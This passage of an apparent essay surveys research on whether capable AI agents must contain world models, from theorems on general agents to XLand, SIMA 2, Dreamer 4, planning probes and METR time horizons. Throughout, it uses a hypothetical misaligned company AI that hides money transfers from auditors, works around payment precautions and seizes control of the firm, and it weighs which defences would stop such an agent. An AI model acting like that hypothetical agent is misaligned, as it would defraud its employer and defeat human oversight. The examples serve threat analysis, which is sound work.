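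Richens and colleagues reach a conclusion that supports the argument from complexity. If a general agent must have an accurate world model, then training such an agent is at least as hard as learning the model. Learning a model of the real world is difficult because the world is open-ended and unpredictable, and data about it are limited. They infer that general agents are effectively confined to domains where it is feasible to learn the dynamics and use them to plan far ahead. In other domains, an agent has no guarantee of succeeding at long tasks and has to learn as it goes, no faster than results arrive. They expect real environments to be more restrictive than the simple ones in their proof.

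This is good support for premise 2 for general agents. How much it adds to premise 3 depends on what "accurate" means. In the theorem, it means knowing the probabilities of outcomes, not the outcomes themselves. Someone who knows that each of the 37 numbers on a roulette wheel comes up one time in 37 has a perfect model of the wheel in this sense, even though they can't predict a spin. An agent could likewise know how often a pinball ends up in each part of the table without being able to predict its path for twelve bounces. Chaos alone therefore doesn't prevent an agent from having an accurate model, but a large world does, because the agent doesn't know the possible outcomes or their probabilities keep changing.

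The failure rate is also measured relative to the best possible agent. If that agent had only a 5 percent chance of taking control of a country, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 would have a 4.5 percent chance. It would be highly competent by the theorem's standard, even though it would nearly always fail. People would then be safe because the task is hard for any agent, and the agent's model could still be excellent.

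Finally, an agent may succeed without a guarantee of success. The inference rules out only reliable performance across all goals in a domain nobody can learn, so an agent could still fail at most goals there and succeed at a harmful one.

### Agents that guess and agents that cannot see

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state of its environment. Few real agents meet either condition. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that may choose at random and may see only part of their environment's state.

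An agent could toss a coin to decide which flag to raise. Since the probabilities of the two alternatives add up to 1, it would succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent. Its failure rate would be at most 0.5, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5, and proves a somewhat looser limit on the error. For the canal, with a failure rate of 0.1 and a goal depth of 101, the limit is about 0.12 instead of 0.075.

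Cifuentes also proves that the theorem holds when the agent sees only part of the state, even if every state looks the same to it. He admits that this is counterintuitive. It holds because the goals in the proof refer to the true states, which the agent can reach by moving at random after its first choice. The agent needs knowledge only to make that choice, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. If the goals refer to what the agent observes, the result no longer holds, and the agent may not need to know the underlying world. For example, an AI whose goal is a high bank balance on its screen has to know what changes the number, but not whether the money exists.

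Nayebi weakens another assumption by limiting only the agent's average failure rate over a set of tests. Each test is a bet on whether something will happen after a given series of actions. If the event's probability differs from one half by *m*, and the agent makes the wrong bet with probability *w*, its failure rate on that test is

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

If an event has an 80 percent chance of happening, an agent with a failure rate of 0.05 can bet wrongly on it only about 7 percent of the time. If the chance is 51 percent, an agent that bet wrongly every time would have a failure rate of only 0.04. So a successful agent has to be right about events that are clearly likely or unlikely, but it can be ignorant about those with a nearly even chance.

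Such bets show only whether a probability is above or below one half. An agent that thinks an event is 60 percent likely makes the same bet as one that thinks it is 90 percent likely, and Nayebi proves that even perfect betting on these tests may not reveal the probabilities. To recover them, a tester has to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the lottery when that chance is 70 percent but not when it is 60 percent, its estimate lies in between. With a perfect agent and ten lotteries spread evenly from 5 to 95 percent, the typical error is at most 5 percentage points.

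Nayebi concludes that an agent needs the knowledge its tasks test, and that no theorem can show it needs more. The range of the agent's tasks is therefore the important quantity.

### A model in pieces

No real agent is equally competent everywhere. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent cannot keep its failure rate under any fixed bound below 1 as goals become arbitrarily deep. Intuitively, small shortfalls compound over many stages, like the risk per step in Barak and Edelman's argument about training. However, the proof covers only agents without memory, which can't keep track of the sub-goals they have already achieved, so their failure at deep goals is unsurprising.

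Lu and colleagues make a more useful point about partial knowledge. Long tasks often depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website or submitting a form. An agent must know how those steps work, but it may be completely wrong about parts of the environment it never uses. They therefore test one transition at a time, with goals whose best possible chance of success depends only on that transition's probability. The agent might have to choose, for example, between arriving on time exactly 24 times and exactly 25 times. For a transition that passes, the error is at most

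1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

If *P* is 0.5, *n* is 100 and the failure rate is 0.01, this comes to about 0.008, compared with 0.071 under the original formula. The second term does not shrink as goals get deeper, so the new limit is better only if the agent is nearly perfect on that transition.

In one test, Lu and colleagues trained an agent on limited experience of a maze with 625 cells. When they put a key and a door at places where the agent's model had passed their method's check, the agent regularly fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at places where the model had failed, the agent behaved erratically and often went round in circles. The test shows that the method can locate the good parts of a model, but because this agent planned with a model it had built from its experience, the test doesn't show that agents without a built-in model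 acquire one.

The method has a practical drawback: the tester must already know the true transition probability or have a good estimate of it. Lu and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour alone is not enough to reveal its model of the world. When an agent performs badly, an observer can always invent a false world in which the same behaviour would have been sensible, so the observer may be unable to tell whether the agent has a bad model or plans badly with a good one.

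To move money out of one company, a misaligned agent would need to model only the few steps the money has to pass through, not the whole economy. It would need to know, for example, how the bank approves large transfers and when someone checks the ledger.

### The information needed for a single goal

The most extreme case is an agent with one goal that never changes. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much the best policy for such a goal reveals about the environment. The agent's reward depends on its state, and its policy lists one action for each state. With *m* actions and *n* states (*n* no longer stands for goal depth), there are mⁿ possible policies.

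Suppose that before seeing the policy, we consider every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely. Harwood and colleagues prove that in almost every environment exactly one policy is best, and that every policy is best in an equal share of the environments. The shares are equal because we can take an environment where one policy is best and swap the effects of its actions, which gives us an equally likely environment where a different policy is best. Learning which policy is best therefore reduces the possibilities to one part in mⁿ. The information this gives us is exactly

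log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits.

For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, as much information as the answers to 46 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. A complete world model has 20 transition probabilities for each action in each state. Only 19 of them are free, because they add up to 1, so the model has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free probabilities. Recording them to the nearest percentage point would take about 7,200 bits, more than 150 times as much as the policy.

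The result holds whether the agent maximizes its total reward over a fixed period, its long-run average reward, or a sum that gives less weight to later rewards. It also holds for other starting assumptions about the environment, as long as swapping the actions leaves those assumptions unchanged. But it covers only perfect policies that use no randomness or memory, for agents that see the true state.

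The figure of 46 bits measures what an observer learns from the finished policy, and developers might need far more information to find that policy. The figure also doesn't imply that the agent understands anything. Even a policy of always pressing the same button carries 46 bits, because knowing that it is the best policy rules out every environment in which another button would sometimes be better. By the same measure, the brick that holds the door open carries information about the wind if we know that nothing would have worked better.

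The amount of information grows quickly in realistic settings. If a situation has 30 features that can each be present or absent, it has more than a billion possible states, and the best policy for choosing among five actions carries about 2.5 billion bits of information. But an agent needs good responses only to the situations it meets, which may be a tiny fraction of the total.

### When the environment changes

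A list of actions is right for only one environment. If the rules change, the agent cannot work out a new list from the old one. A world model is easier to repair, because the agent can correct the part that changed and plan again.

In 2024, before their work on general agents, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it performs well across a large enough range of changes to its environment. A causal model shows what causes what, as well as the transition probabilities. For example, suppose that fuel prices and shipping rates always rise together. An agent with many goals in an unchanging market only has to know that they do. If the government caps fuel prices, the agent also has to know whether expensive fuel was causing the high rates or strong demand was causing both. From this result and the one on general agents, Richens and colleagues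 conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

In both of these theorems, the agent knows which goal or environment it is dealing with. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that may be in any of several environments and has to find out from experience which one it is in. Sometimes two environments lead to the same crucial situation but require different actions there. The paper proves that if an agent does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory when it reaches that situation must differ between the two environments.

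The paper also calculates how different the memories must be. Suppose that the agent always reaches the crucial situation, that later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and that the agent's overall shortfall in reward is a tenth of what it would lose by choosing wrongly there. Then someone who read its memory at that moment could tell the two environments apart at least 90 percent of the time. The agent does not have to distinguish environments in which the same action works, so it does not need to know which one it is in if a single plan succeeds in all of them.

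Nayebi reaches a similar conclusion with bets. Suppose the shipping company's AI sees the same bank balance on two mornings. On one, an auditor has been asking questions all week, so a large transfer has an 80 percent chance of being noticed. On the other, the chance is 20 percent. If the AI's memory does not distinguish between the two mornings, any bet it makes about the transfer will be right half the time on average, when it could have been right 80 percent of the time. That shortfall of 30 percentage points, divided by the achievable 80, gives a failure rate of 0.375, which the AI cannot reduce by reasoning harder about the balance.

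None of these theorems deals with opponents, but the auditor example shows why opponents matter. Defenders change the environment and try to hide the changes from the agent. If a company can switch ten precautions on or off, such as a second signature on payments or a daily limit on transfers, the agent may face any of 1,024 environments. It does not need 1,024 plans, because many precautions will not affect what it should do, but it has to notice which of the others are in force and know how to respond. Defenders also choose their changes to cause trouble, which probably makes them harder to cope with than changes that happen by chance.

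How much an agent must model therefore depends largely on how many different things it has to do. In the environment with 20 states, the best policies for 156 unrelated goals, stored separately, would take up more space than a world model from which the agent could work out all of them. For a single goal in a world that stays the same, the agent needs less than one percent of that information. Premise 2 is close to the truth for an agent that must handle whatever people ask of it, but far from it for an agent with one fixed aim that nobody resists. Resistance would turn the second agent's one task into many, so it would have to model more. How much more depends on the harm it intends, and especially on whether it can finish before the defenders respond.

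## What agents trained in open-ended environments learn

A company can combine its precautions in too many ways for an agent to rehearse them all. Developers of useful agents face the same problem because a household robot will have to work in thousands of kitchens they have never seen. Some researchers therefore train agents in open-ended environments, where the range of tasks is so large, or grows so much, that no agent can practise them all. They hope that an agent trained on varied tasks will cope with unfamiliar situations.

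If agents trained this way can do well in unfamiliar worlds, that counts against the strong version of the argument from complexity. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a machine can't respond suitably to a situation it has no adequate model of. An agent that does well in an unfamiliar world has either a model that still applies there or rules that work without one. Its success alone doesn't show which, so researchers have also begun to look inside the trained systems.

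### Games made by a program

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a DeepMind program that generates small three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. The program lays out floors and walls, then scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Up to three players enter, each with a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds.

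The program builds each player's goal from simple relations, such as being near something, holding it or seeing it. One player's goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. If one player has to see the other, and the other has to stay out of sight, the game is hide and seek. Players know their own goals but not their opponents'. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and a player scores a point for each step in which its goal is met.

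Training on a fixed mixture of these tasks did not produce a capable agent. Stooke and colleagues had to keep changing the mixture in response to the agents' performance, and they trained each generation of agents to build on what the previous one had learned. The final agent had played 700,000 different games, and the researchers tested it on games and worlds they had not used in training. It had never played capture the flag, for instance, but it found the opponent's cube and carried it home. It scored in every test level that a human could solve, though a player can score without playing well.

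Some of the agent's habits were useful in many games without being the best approach to any of them. If it did not know how to reach its goal, it experimented until it recognised that the goal was satisfied. It sought out other players to see what they were doing, even when its goal did not mention them. If another player was holding an object it needed, it removed that player, whatever the player intended. These habits resemble the heuristics and feedback described earlier. An agent that can recognise success and keep trying does not have to predict which action will work.

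DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), also faced hidden rules. Two objects might turn into a third when they touched, and the agent could discover which two only by experiment. It had several attempts at each task and could remember earlier ones. Training rewarded its total score over all attempts, so an experiment that wasted the first attempt could still raise the total. On hand-designed tasks it had not seen before, the agent improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players.

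This qualifies Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI systems will acquire most of their abilities in training and relatively few "on the job". They estimate that a worker reads about two million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year, while a future AI might train on a trillion. Reading that many would take the worker 500,000 years. (The essay says five million.) The Adaptive Agent learned little on the job by that measure, but in training it had acquired the ability to learn a new task in a few minutes.

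### Video games the agent has not played

All XLand worlds have the same physics and controls, so even a new one is familiar in many ways. Commercial video games differ much more from one another. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays them as a person would, by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The team trained a small version of Google's Gemini model, mostly on recordings of people playing, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The training covered seven commercial games and three research environments.

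SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that SIMA 2 completed 65 percent of tasks, compared with 31 percent for its predecessor and 71 percent for people. This matches the team's report that SIMA 2 roughly doubled the earlier agent's success rate in its training games. People would have done better with more time, because some tasks allowed only three seconds.

The team also tested SIMA 2 on two games it had not trained on. In ASKA, the player builds a Viking village, and in Minecraft, the player digs, builds and tries to survive in a randomly generated landscape. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, while its predecessor managed two. These figures count kinds of task rather than attempts, so SIMA 2's success rate per attempt may have been much lower.

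For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played these two. On their first attempts, they succeeded at about 19 percent of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32 percent of a sample of ASKA tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a human beginner. But people learned a game's basic workings within two or three tasks, which is why the team counted only their first attempts. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, whereas the agent failed because it explored badly.

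Minecraft was also partly familiar to SIMA 2, because its underlying Gemini model had learned from the many texts about the game on the internet. ASKA, released in 2024, is a better test of unfamiliar conditions, though it too involves gathering wood and using menus.

Knowing about games was not enough to play them well. Without training on gameplay, the small Gemini model succeeded at 3.2 percent of tasks in the ten training environments, and a larger one at 7.0 percent. A language model may be able to explain how to build a campfire but be unable to walk to the woodpile in a game. The agent needs the information in a form it can use to choose its next action.

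SIMA 2 could also practise in a new game without human examples. One copy of Gemini suggested tasks, and another scored videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. At first SIMA 2 succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA. After several rounds of practice it passed all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience. Because the same judge supplied both the training signal and the final scores, the agent may partly have learned what the judge scored highly. But its progress through the game, which was measured without the judge, also improved. With a person giving instructions, it got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour.

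The team repeated the exercise in photorealistic worlds created by Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates explorable scenes from descriptions. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, for example by looking for a lollipop in a sweet shop, and afterwards did better at most tasks in natural scenes, such as finding a red mushroom. It had learned something about searching that also applied outside cities. Most of these tasks involved finding the way to something, which is a small part of what an agent in an office or a factory has to do.

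These results are strong evidence against the claim that machines can act only in situations someone has prepared them for. They are weaker evidence about how machines would act in large worlds. A new game has unfamiliar menus and monsters, but its designers made it learnable, and its rules don't change while the player learns them.

### Does the training signal fade?

Minecraft is also a good test of Barak and Edelman's claim that the training signal may fade exponentially with the length of a task. A standard challenge is to start with nothing and get a diamond. The player has to chop wood, make tools, mine stone, find and smelt iron, and dig deep underground with an iron pickaxe. This takes experienced players an average of 20 minutes and about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

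If each action had a one in a thousand chance of ruining the attempt, the agent would get a diamond about once in 27 billion attempts, by Barak and Edelman's formula, (1 − p)^H. If diamonds were the only source of reward, it would never learn anything. To succeed half the time, it would have to cut the risk to about one in 35,000 per action. Real mistakes are not so evenly spread, and many can be undone, but agents that start from random behaviour do get stuck in this way. In OpenAI's Video PreTraining project (2022), such an agent earned almost no reward. Another agent, which had first learned to imitate human players, went on to make a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of ten-minute games.

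Imitation helps because the agent begins with behaviour that sometimes succeeds. Developers can also start the agent near the end of the task. If each action still has a one in a thousand risk of failure, an agent that starts 500 actions from the goal reaches it 61 percent of the time. Once it has mastered that stretch, it can start further back. The SIMA Team did something similar. They searched recordings of human play for moments when a player had achieved something, and used nearby saved positions as starting points. They also discarded tasks that people couldn't finish within a time limit.

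A curriculum, which presents tasks in an order suited to the learner, works on the same principle. Stooke and colleagues found that training from scratch on a new task often failed completely. An agent that had already trained on XLand's changing mixture of games could improve drastically at such a task after 30 minutes of further training. It had learned enough from the varied games to reach the reward occasionally, and ordinary reinforcement could then improve its performance.

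Rewards along the way are another remedy. Imagine a task with twelve stages, each of which an untrained agent completes a tenth of the time. With a reward only at the end, it succeeds once in a trillion attempts. With a reward at each stage, it can learn the first stage, then the second, and so on. If practice raises its success rate to 90 percent on each of the first eleven stages, it will complete the twelfth in

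0.9¹¹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.03

of its attempts, or about one in 32, which is often enough to learn from. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents an agent trained like this, with rewards for twelve milestones from the first log to the diamond. It was the first to find diamonds from scratch without human data or a curriculum. Every copy the researchers trained found one within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play.

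Intermediate rewards do not make an agent reliable at the whole task. An agent that completes each of twelve stages 90 percent of the time finishes only 28 percent of its attempts.

### Practising inside a prediction

An agent with an accurate learned simulator can go back and try another move, as AlphaZero could in chess. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, built an agent, Dreamer 4, that learned to play Minecraft without practising in the game itself. They trained a neural network on 2,541 hours of recorded human play to predict what would appear on the screen after each key press or mouse movement. The agent first imitated the recorded players, then practised in the network's simulation of the game. Each practice session began at a moment in the recordings, and the agent could return to that moment and try something different.

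Hafner and colleagues then put Dreamer 4 into 1,000 new worlds in the real game, for an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of them, an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and found a diamond in seven worlds (0.7 percent). Another agent was built on a language model with far more general knowledge but only imitated the recordings, and it made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent. Practice inside the simulator made the most difference at the hardest milestones, where the signal should be weakest.

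The agent completed a very long task, but rarely. Only about one in forty of the games in which it made an iron pickaxe ended with a diamond. An experienced player would find diamonds in most hour-long games. The researchers also helped the agent with planning by giving it a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks to follow.

To test the simulator, Hafner and colleagues asked a person to play inside it. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with five in the best earlier simulator, which tended to finish a half-built wall by generating a large structure. But Dreamer 4's simulator uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play to generate what comes next. If a player turns away from a house for longer than that, the house may have changed when they turn back. Objects in the player's bag sometimes changed too.

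Simulators may need action labels for only a small part of their training video. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the key presses for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the simulator responded to actions nearly as accurately as one trained with all of them, learning the rest from video alone. A simulator given key presses only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape also predicted their effects fairly well in two very different regions of the game, which it had seen only in video without key presses. If the same is true of the real world, developers could train simulators on the enormous stock of online video, most of which comes without a record of the actions taken.

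Newer simulators cover more kinds of scene but run only for short periods. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced the successor to Genie 3 at the end of October. Genie 4 adds sound and lets people change the world by typing instructions while they explore it. On its product page, also titled *Genie 4*, Google DeepMind lists training agents such as SIMA as a future use. The company says continuous interaction is limited to around a minute, about a twentieth of the time a good player needs to find a diamond, and warns that objects drift or change as a simulation runs.

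The training signal fades if an agent starts from nothing and gets a reward only at the end. Developers avoid this problem by supplying aids such as human examples, saved positions, milestones or a simulator. They have all of these for Minecraft, but for running a company over a decade they have few recordings to imitate, no saved positions, and little agreement about which milestones indicate eventual success. Rewarding the AI for each quarter's profits might teach it to neglect research and maintenance.

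However, an agent may be able to carry out a long task without having learned it as a whole. Nobody would train the shipping company's AI to seize control of the firm or reward it for each milestone on the way, but its ordinary work could teach it to write persuasive emails, arrange transfers and follow a plan. The fading signal limits how well training can teach it to combine these skills over several years. It doesn't limit the skills themselves, and we can infer little from it about an agent that can reason out how to combine them.

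Barak and Edelman asked for experiments on how noise and unpredictability affect reinforcement learning in models of different sizes. Minecraft is too predictable for these experiments. Its landscape varies, but an iron pickaxe always takes the same ingredients. A better test would change the rules during the game and measure how quickly the agents recover.

### A plan inside a model-free agent

Dreamer 4 has a world model because its designers built one. It is harder to tell whether an agent trained only to act has one. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes a test based on behaviour. An agent that repeats a failed action is behaving like a model-free system, while one that identifies the kind of error and changes its strategy is behaving like a model-based system. But an agent could pass by following the rule "if something fails, try something else", which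 might also explain the XLand agent's experiments. To confirm that an agent is planning, researchers therefore need to examine the inside of its network as well as its behaviour.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid of 64 squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had learned entirely by trial and error, over 250 million moves, and its designers had given it no component for predicting or planning.

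Bush and colleagues guessed that if the network planned, it would keep track of the direction from which it would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. They tested this with probes, which are simple formulas for predicting a fact from a network's internal numbers. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square, and had to output up, down, left, right or never. These probes were right far more often than similar ones given the board itself, so the network must have done most of the computation needed to predict the moves.

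Together, the answers for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent seemed to extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. It sometimes planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves before starting, its plan became more accurate.

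A network might contain a plan without using it, so Bush and colleagues tested whether altering the plan changed the agent's behaviour. They designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result, and changed the network's internal numbers so that the agent would represent the squares on the short route as ones it would never use. They also nudged it towards the first square of the long route. If the plan guided its behaviour, the agent should take the long route, which it would normally avoid. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using patterns from random probes.

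| Network layer altered | Agent walks the long way | With a random pattern | Agent pushes a box the long way | With a random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent therefore used the plan, at least much of the time. Its plans also appeared at about the same stage of training as its ability to benefit from extra time to think. This is good evidence that a model-free agent can learn to predict the consequences of its actions when its tasks require it, as the theorem by Richens and colleagues suggests.

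Sokoban requires planning more than most environments do, because the agent sees the whole board, the rules never change, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. The probes also show only what the agent expects to do, not whether it has a full world model that could predict the result of a push it had no reason to consider.

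### Good directions from a bad map

Other networks perform well even though their internal models of the world make no sense as a whole. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues used turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan to train networks of the kind used in language models. Given a start and a destination, the networks produced a route one turn at a time. Nearly all the turns were legal, and the routes nearly always reached the destination.

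Vafa and colleagues tested whether the networks had learned the street map. If two taxi journeys reach the same junction with the same destination, the same onward routes are possible however the taxis got there, but the networks often treated the two cases differently. When the researchers reconstructed the map that best fitted a network's routes, it contained streets that do not exist, some of them running over other streets or at impossible angles. An engineer who checked only the routes might have concluded that the networks had learned the map.

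The bad map made little difference until the network was forced off its chosen route. The researchers sometimes replaced its chosen turn with another legal one, as if a road had been closed. When they did this at only 1 percent of turns, a network trained on efficient routes reached its destination about two-thirds of the time instead of nearly always. A forty-turn journey has a one in three chance of including at least one such detour, so if journeys were typically about that long, a single detour was usually enough to keep the taxi from reaching its destination.

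A network trained on random wandering through the streets coped with detours much better than one trained on efficient routes, and its map was more coherent. Random routes reach odd places from odd directions, so they show how to recover from a wrong turn more often than efficient routes, which keep to sensible roads. This supports the idea behind XLand that varied experience produces knowledge that still works when conditions change. It also suggests that the weakness came largely from the training data rather than from a general inability of such networks to learn maps.

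In a later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has discovered gravity. They trained it on simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly. Isaac Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers then trained the network a little further to report the forces instead of the positions. If it had already been using something like Newton's law, this should have been easy. Its answers were poor, and the formulas that best fitted them were nonsensical and varied with the sample of solar systems. The network had apparently learned to continue curves of familiar kinds.

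A 2026 study by Ziming Liu and colleagues, *From Kepler to Newton*, partly reversed this result. They had the network predict positions as continuous quantities and trained it with slightly inaccurate inputs, which led it to fit proper ellipses. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it could no longer rely on the shape of the whole orbit and came to represent the forces. The same type of network could learn either the curves or something closer to the law behind them, depending on the training setup.

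### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Language models are similarly successful but untidy at arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) examined how several models answer questions such as 226 − 68. It found many individual neurons that each responded to a simple pattern, and no sign of the procedure children learn at school. One neuron might become active when the answer lay between 150 and 180, and another when a number had a certain last digit. Each neuron raised the probability of the answers that fitted its pattern, and the right answer usually received the most support. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern, the model got worse mainly at the questions that pattern covered.

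*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a tidier division of labour in a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one part of the network estimates that the answer is around 92 while another computes the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it did the sum, the model described carrying the one. This explanation came from what people write about arithmetic and did not match the model's actual computation.

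Researchers disagree about how accurate "a bag of heuristics" is as a description. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found that some of the same models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by a kind of rotation, which is closer to a single general method. Even if the description is right, partial rules can be highly accurate where they overlap enough. They are more likely to fail on unusual questions, such as sums with far more digits than are common in the model's training data. A model that writes out its working or uses a calculator can avoid much of this weakness.

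An agent with a patchy model of the world can therefore be highly skilled in familiar conditions and fail when they change. An agent that performs well may not understand its surroundings well enough to cope with a surprise. But an agent whose map contains nonsense may still be dangerous, since the taxi networks reached nearly every destination when nothing interfered with them. The studies of orbits and taxi routes used fairly small networks, each trained on one kind of data, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often large models trained on a wide range of human writing would fail.

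The detours matter most for people defending against an agent. A company that changes its approval process may defeat an agent that has memorised the old one. The change would be much less effective against an agent that had practised with many different approval processes, just as the network trained on random routes had practised with odd turns.

### What simulated worlds leave out

In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist who studies games, calls playing in real time from the screen alone "hard mode" and says that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games". An agent working in a company's accounts has it easier in some ways, because it can read exact figures from a database and take a minute over each decision, whereas SIMA 2 has to find a deer in constantly changing images and catch it before it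 runs away.

Most of the harder conditions would slow an agent's learning. In a simulated world, mistakes have almost no consequences. A Sokoban agent that jams a box in a corner gets another puzzle, and it can ruin thousands while it learns not to. The shipping company's AI could not learn to hide transfers through repeated failure, because the company might shut it down after the first one. A half-trained robot could also break things or hurt someone in a real building, which is why Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 without access to the game.

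Simulation also produces results quickly. The 30 minutes of further training in XLand consisted of 100 million steps, or about 154 days of experience at 900 steps for every two minutes of play. A company can simulate a warehouse at this speed because it knows how boxes and forklifts behave. Simulating how a new product will sell over the next five years would require somebody to already know a good deal about what customers will want, and running the simulation faster wouldn't make up for not knowing it.

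Human opponents may be the most important thing missing from these environments. XLand's agents became capable partly by learning to play against opponents, but those opponents were other agents produced by the same training. Google DeepMind says Genie 4 still cannot accurately model complex interactions among several independent agents. Developers could have language models play auditors, bankers and police officers, and an agent might learn a lot from deceiving them. But real investigators talk to one another, remember old cases and sometimes act on a hunch months later. An agent trained only against simulated investigators would not know how well its methods worked on real ones until it tried them, and it might not get a second attempt if they failed.

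## How AI agents perform on long and messy tasks

Agents built on language models already work outside simulated worlds. Developers give a model such as Claude or GPT a web browser, a command line and other tools, and the model chooses each step. These agents write software and analyse data, and some have run small shops, so researchers can measure how well they perform as tasks become longer, messier and less familiar.

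### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The agent may finish much faster than a person, so a one-hour horizon doesn't measure how long it can keep running.

METR first timed people with relevant experience on software and research tasks. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, and some of the longest in the original set take about eight hours. It then had each agent attempt the tasks and fitted a curve to the results. The curve has the form

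p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* is 1, an agent with a horizon of 27 hours has an 80 percent chance on tasks that take a person about seven hours.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

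The individual figures are rough. For Opus 4.6, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to test it. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought that guess was much too low, but the guess is close to what METR measured in November on the harder tasks.

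The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But if METR's human times were all off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, and a 27-hour horizon might really be 12 or 62 hours.

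Increasing a task's length by the same multiple does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for them. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, so the later progress is more impressive than it looks on a chart of horizons.

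### When the task is messy

Most of METR's tasks are tidy. The instructions are clear, a computer can score the result, and nothing else changes while the agent works. In 2025 METR checked how much this mattered by scoring its longer tasks on 16 features of messy work. For example, a task got a point if the agent could make an irreversible mistake, if the surroundings changed while it worked, if it had to find information it hadn't been given, or if someone would exploit its errors. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

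Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. An agent that completed half the tasks of a certain length and average messiness would complete about a quarter of equally long tasks that scored three points higher for messiness.

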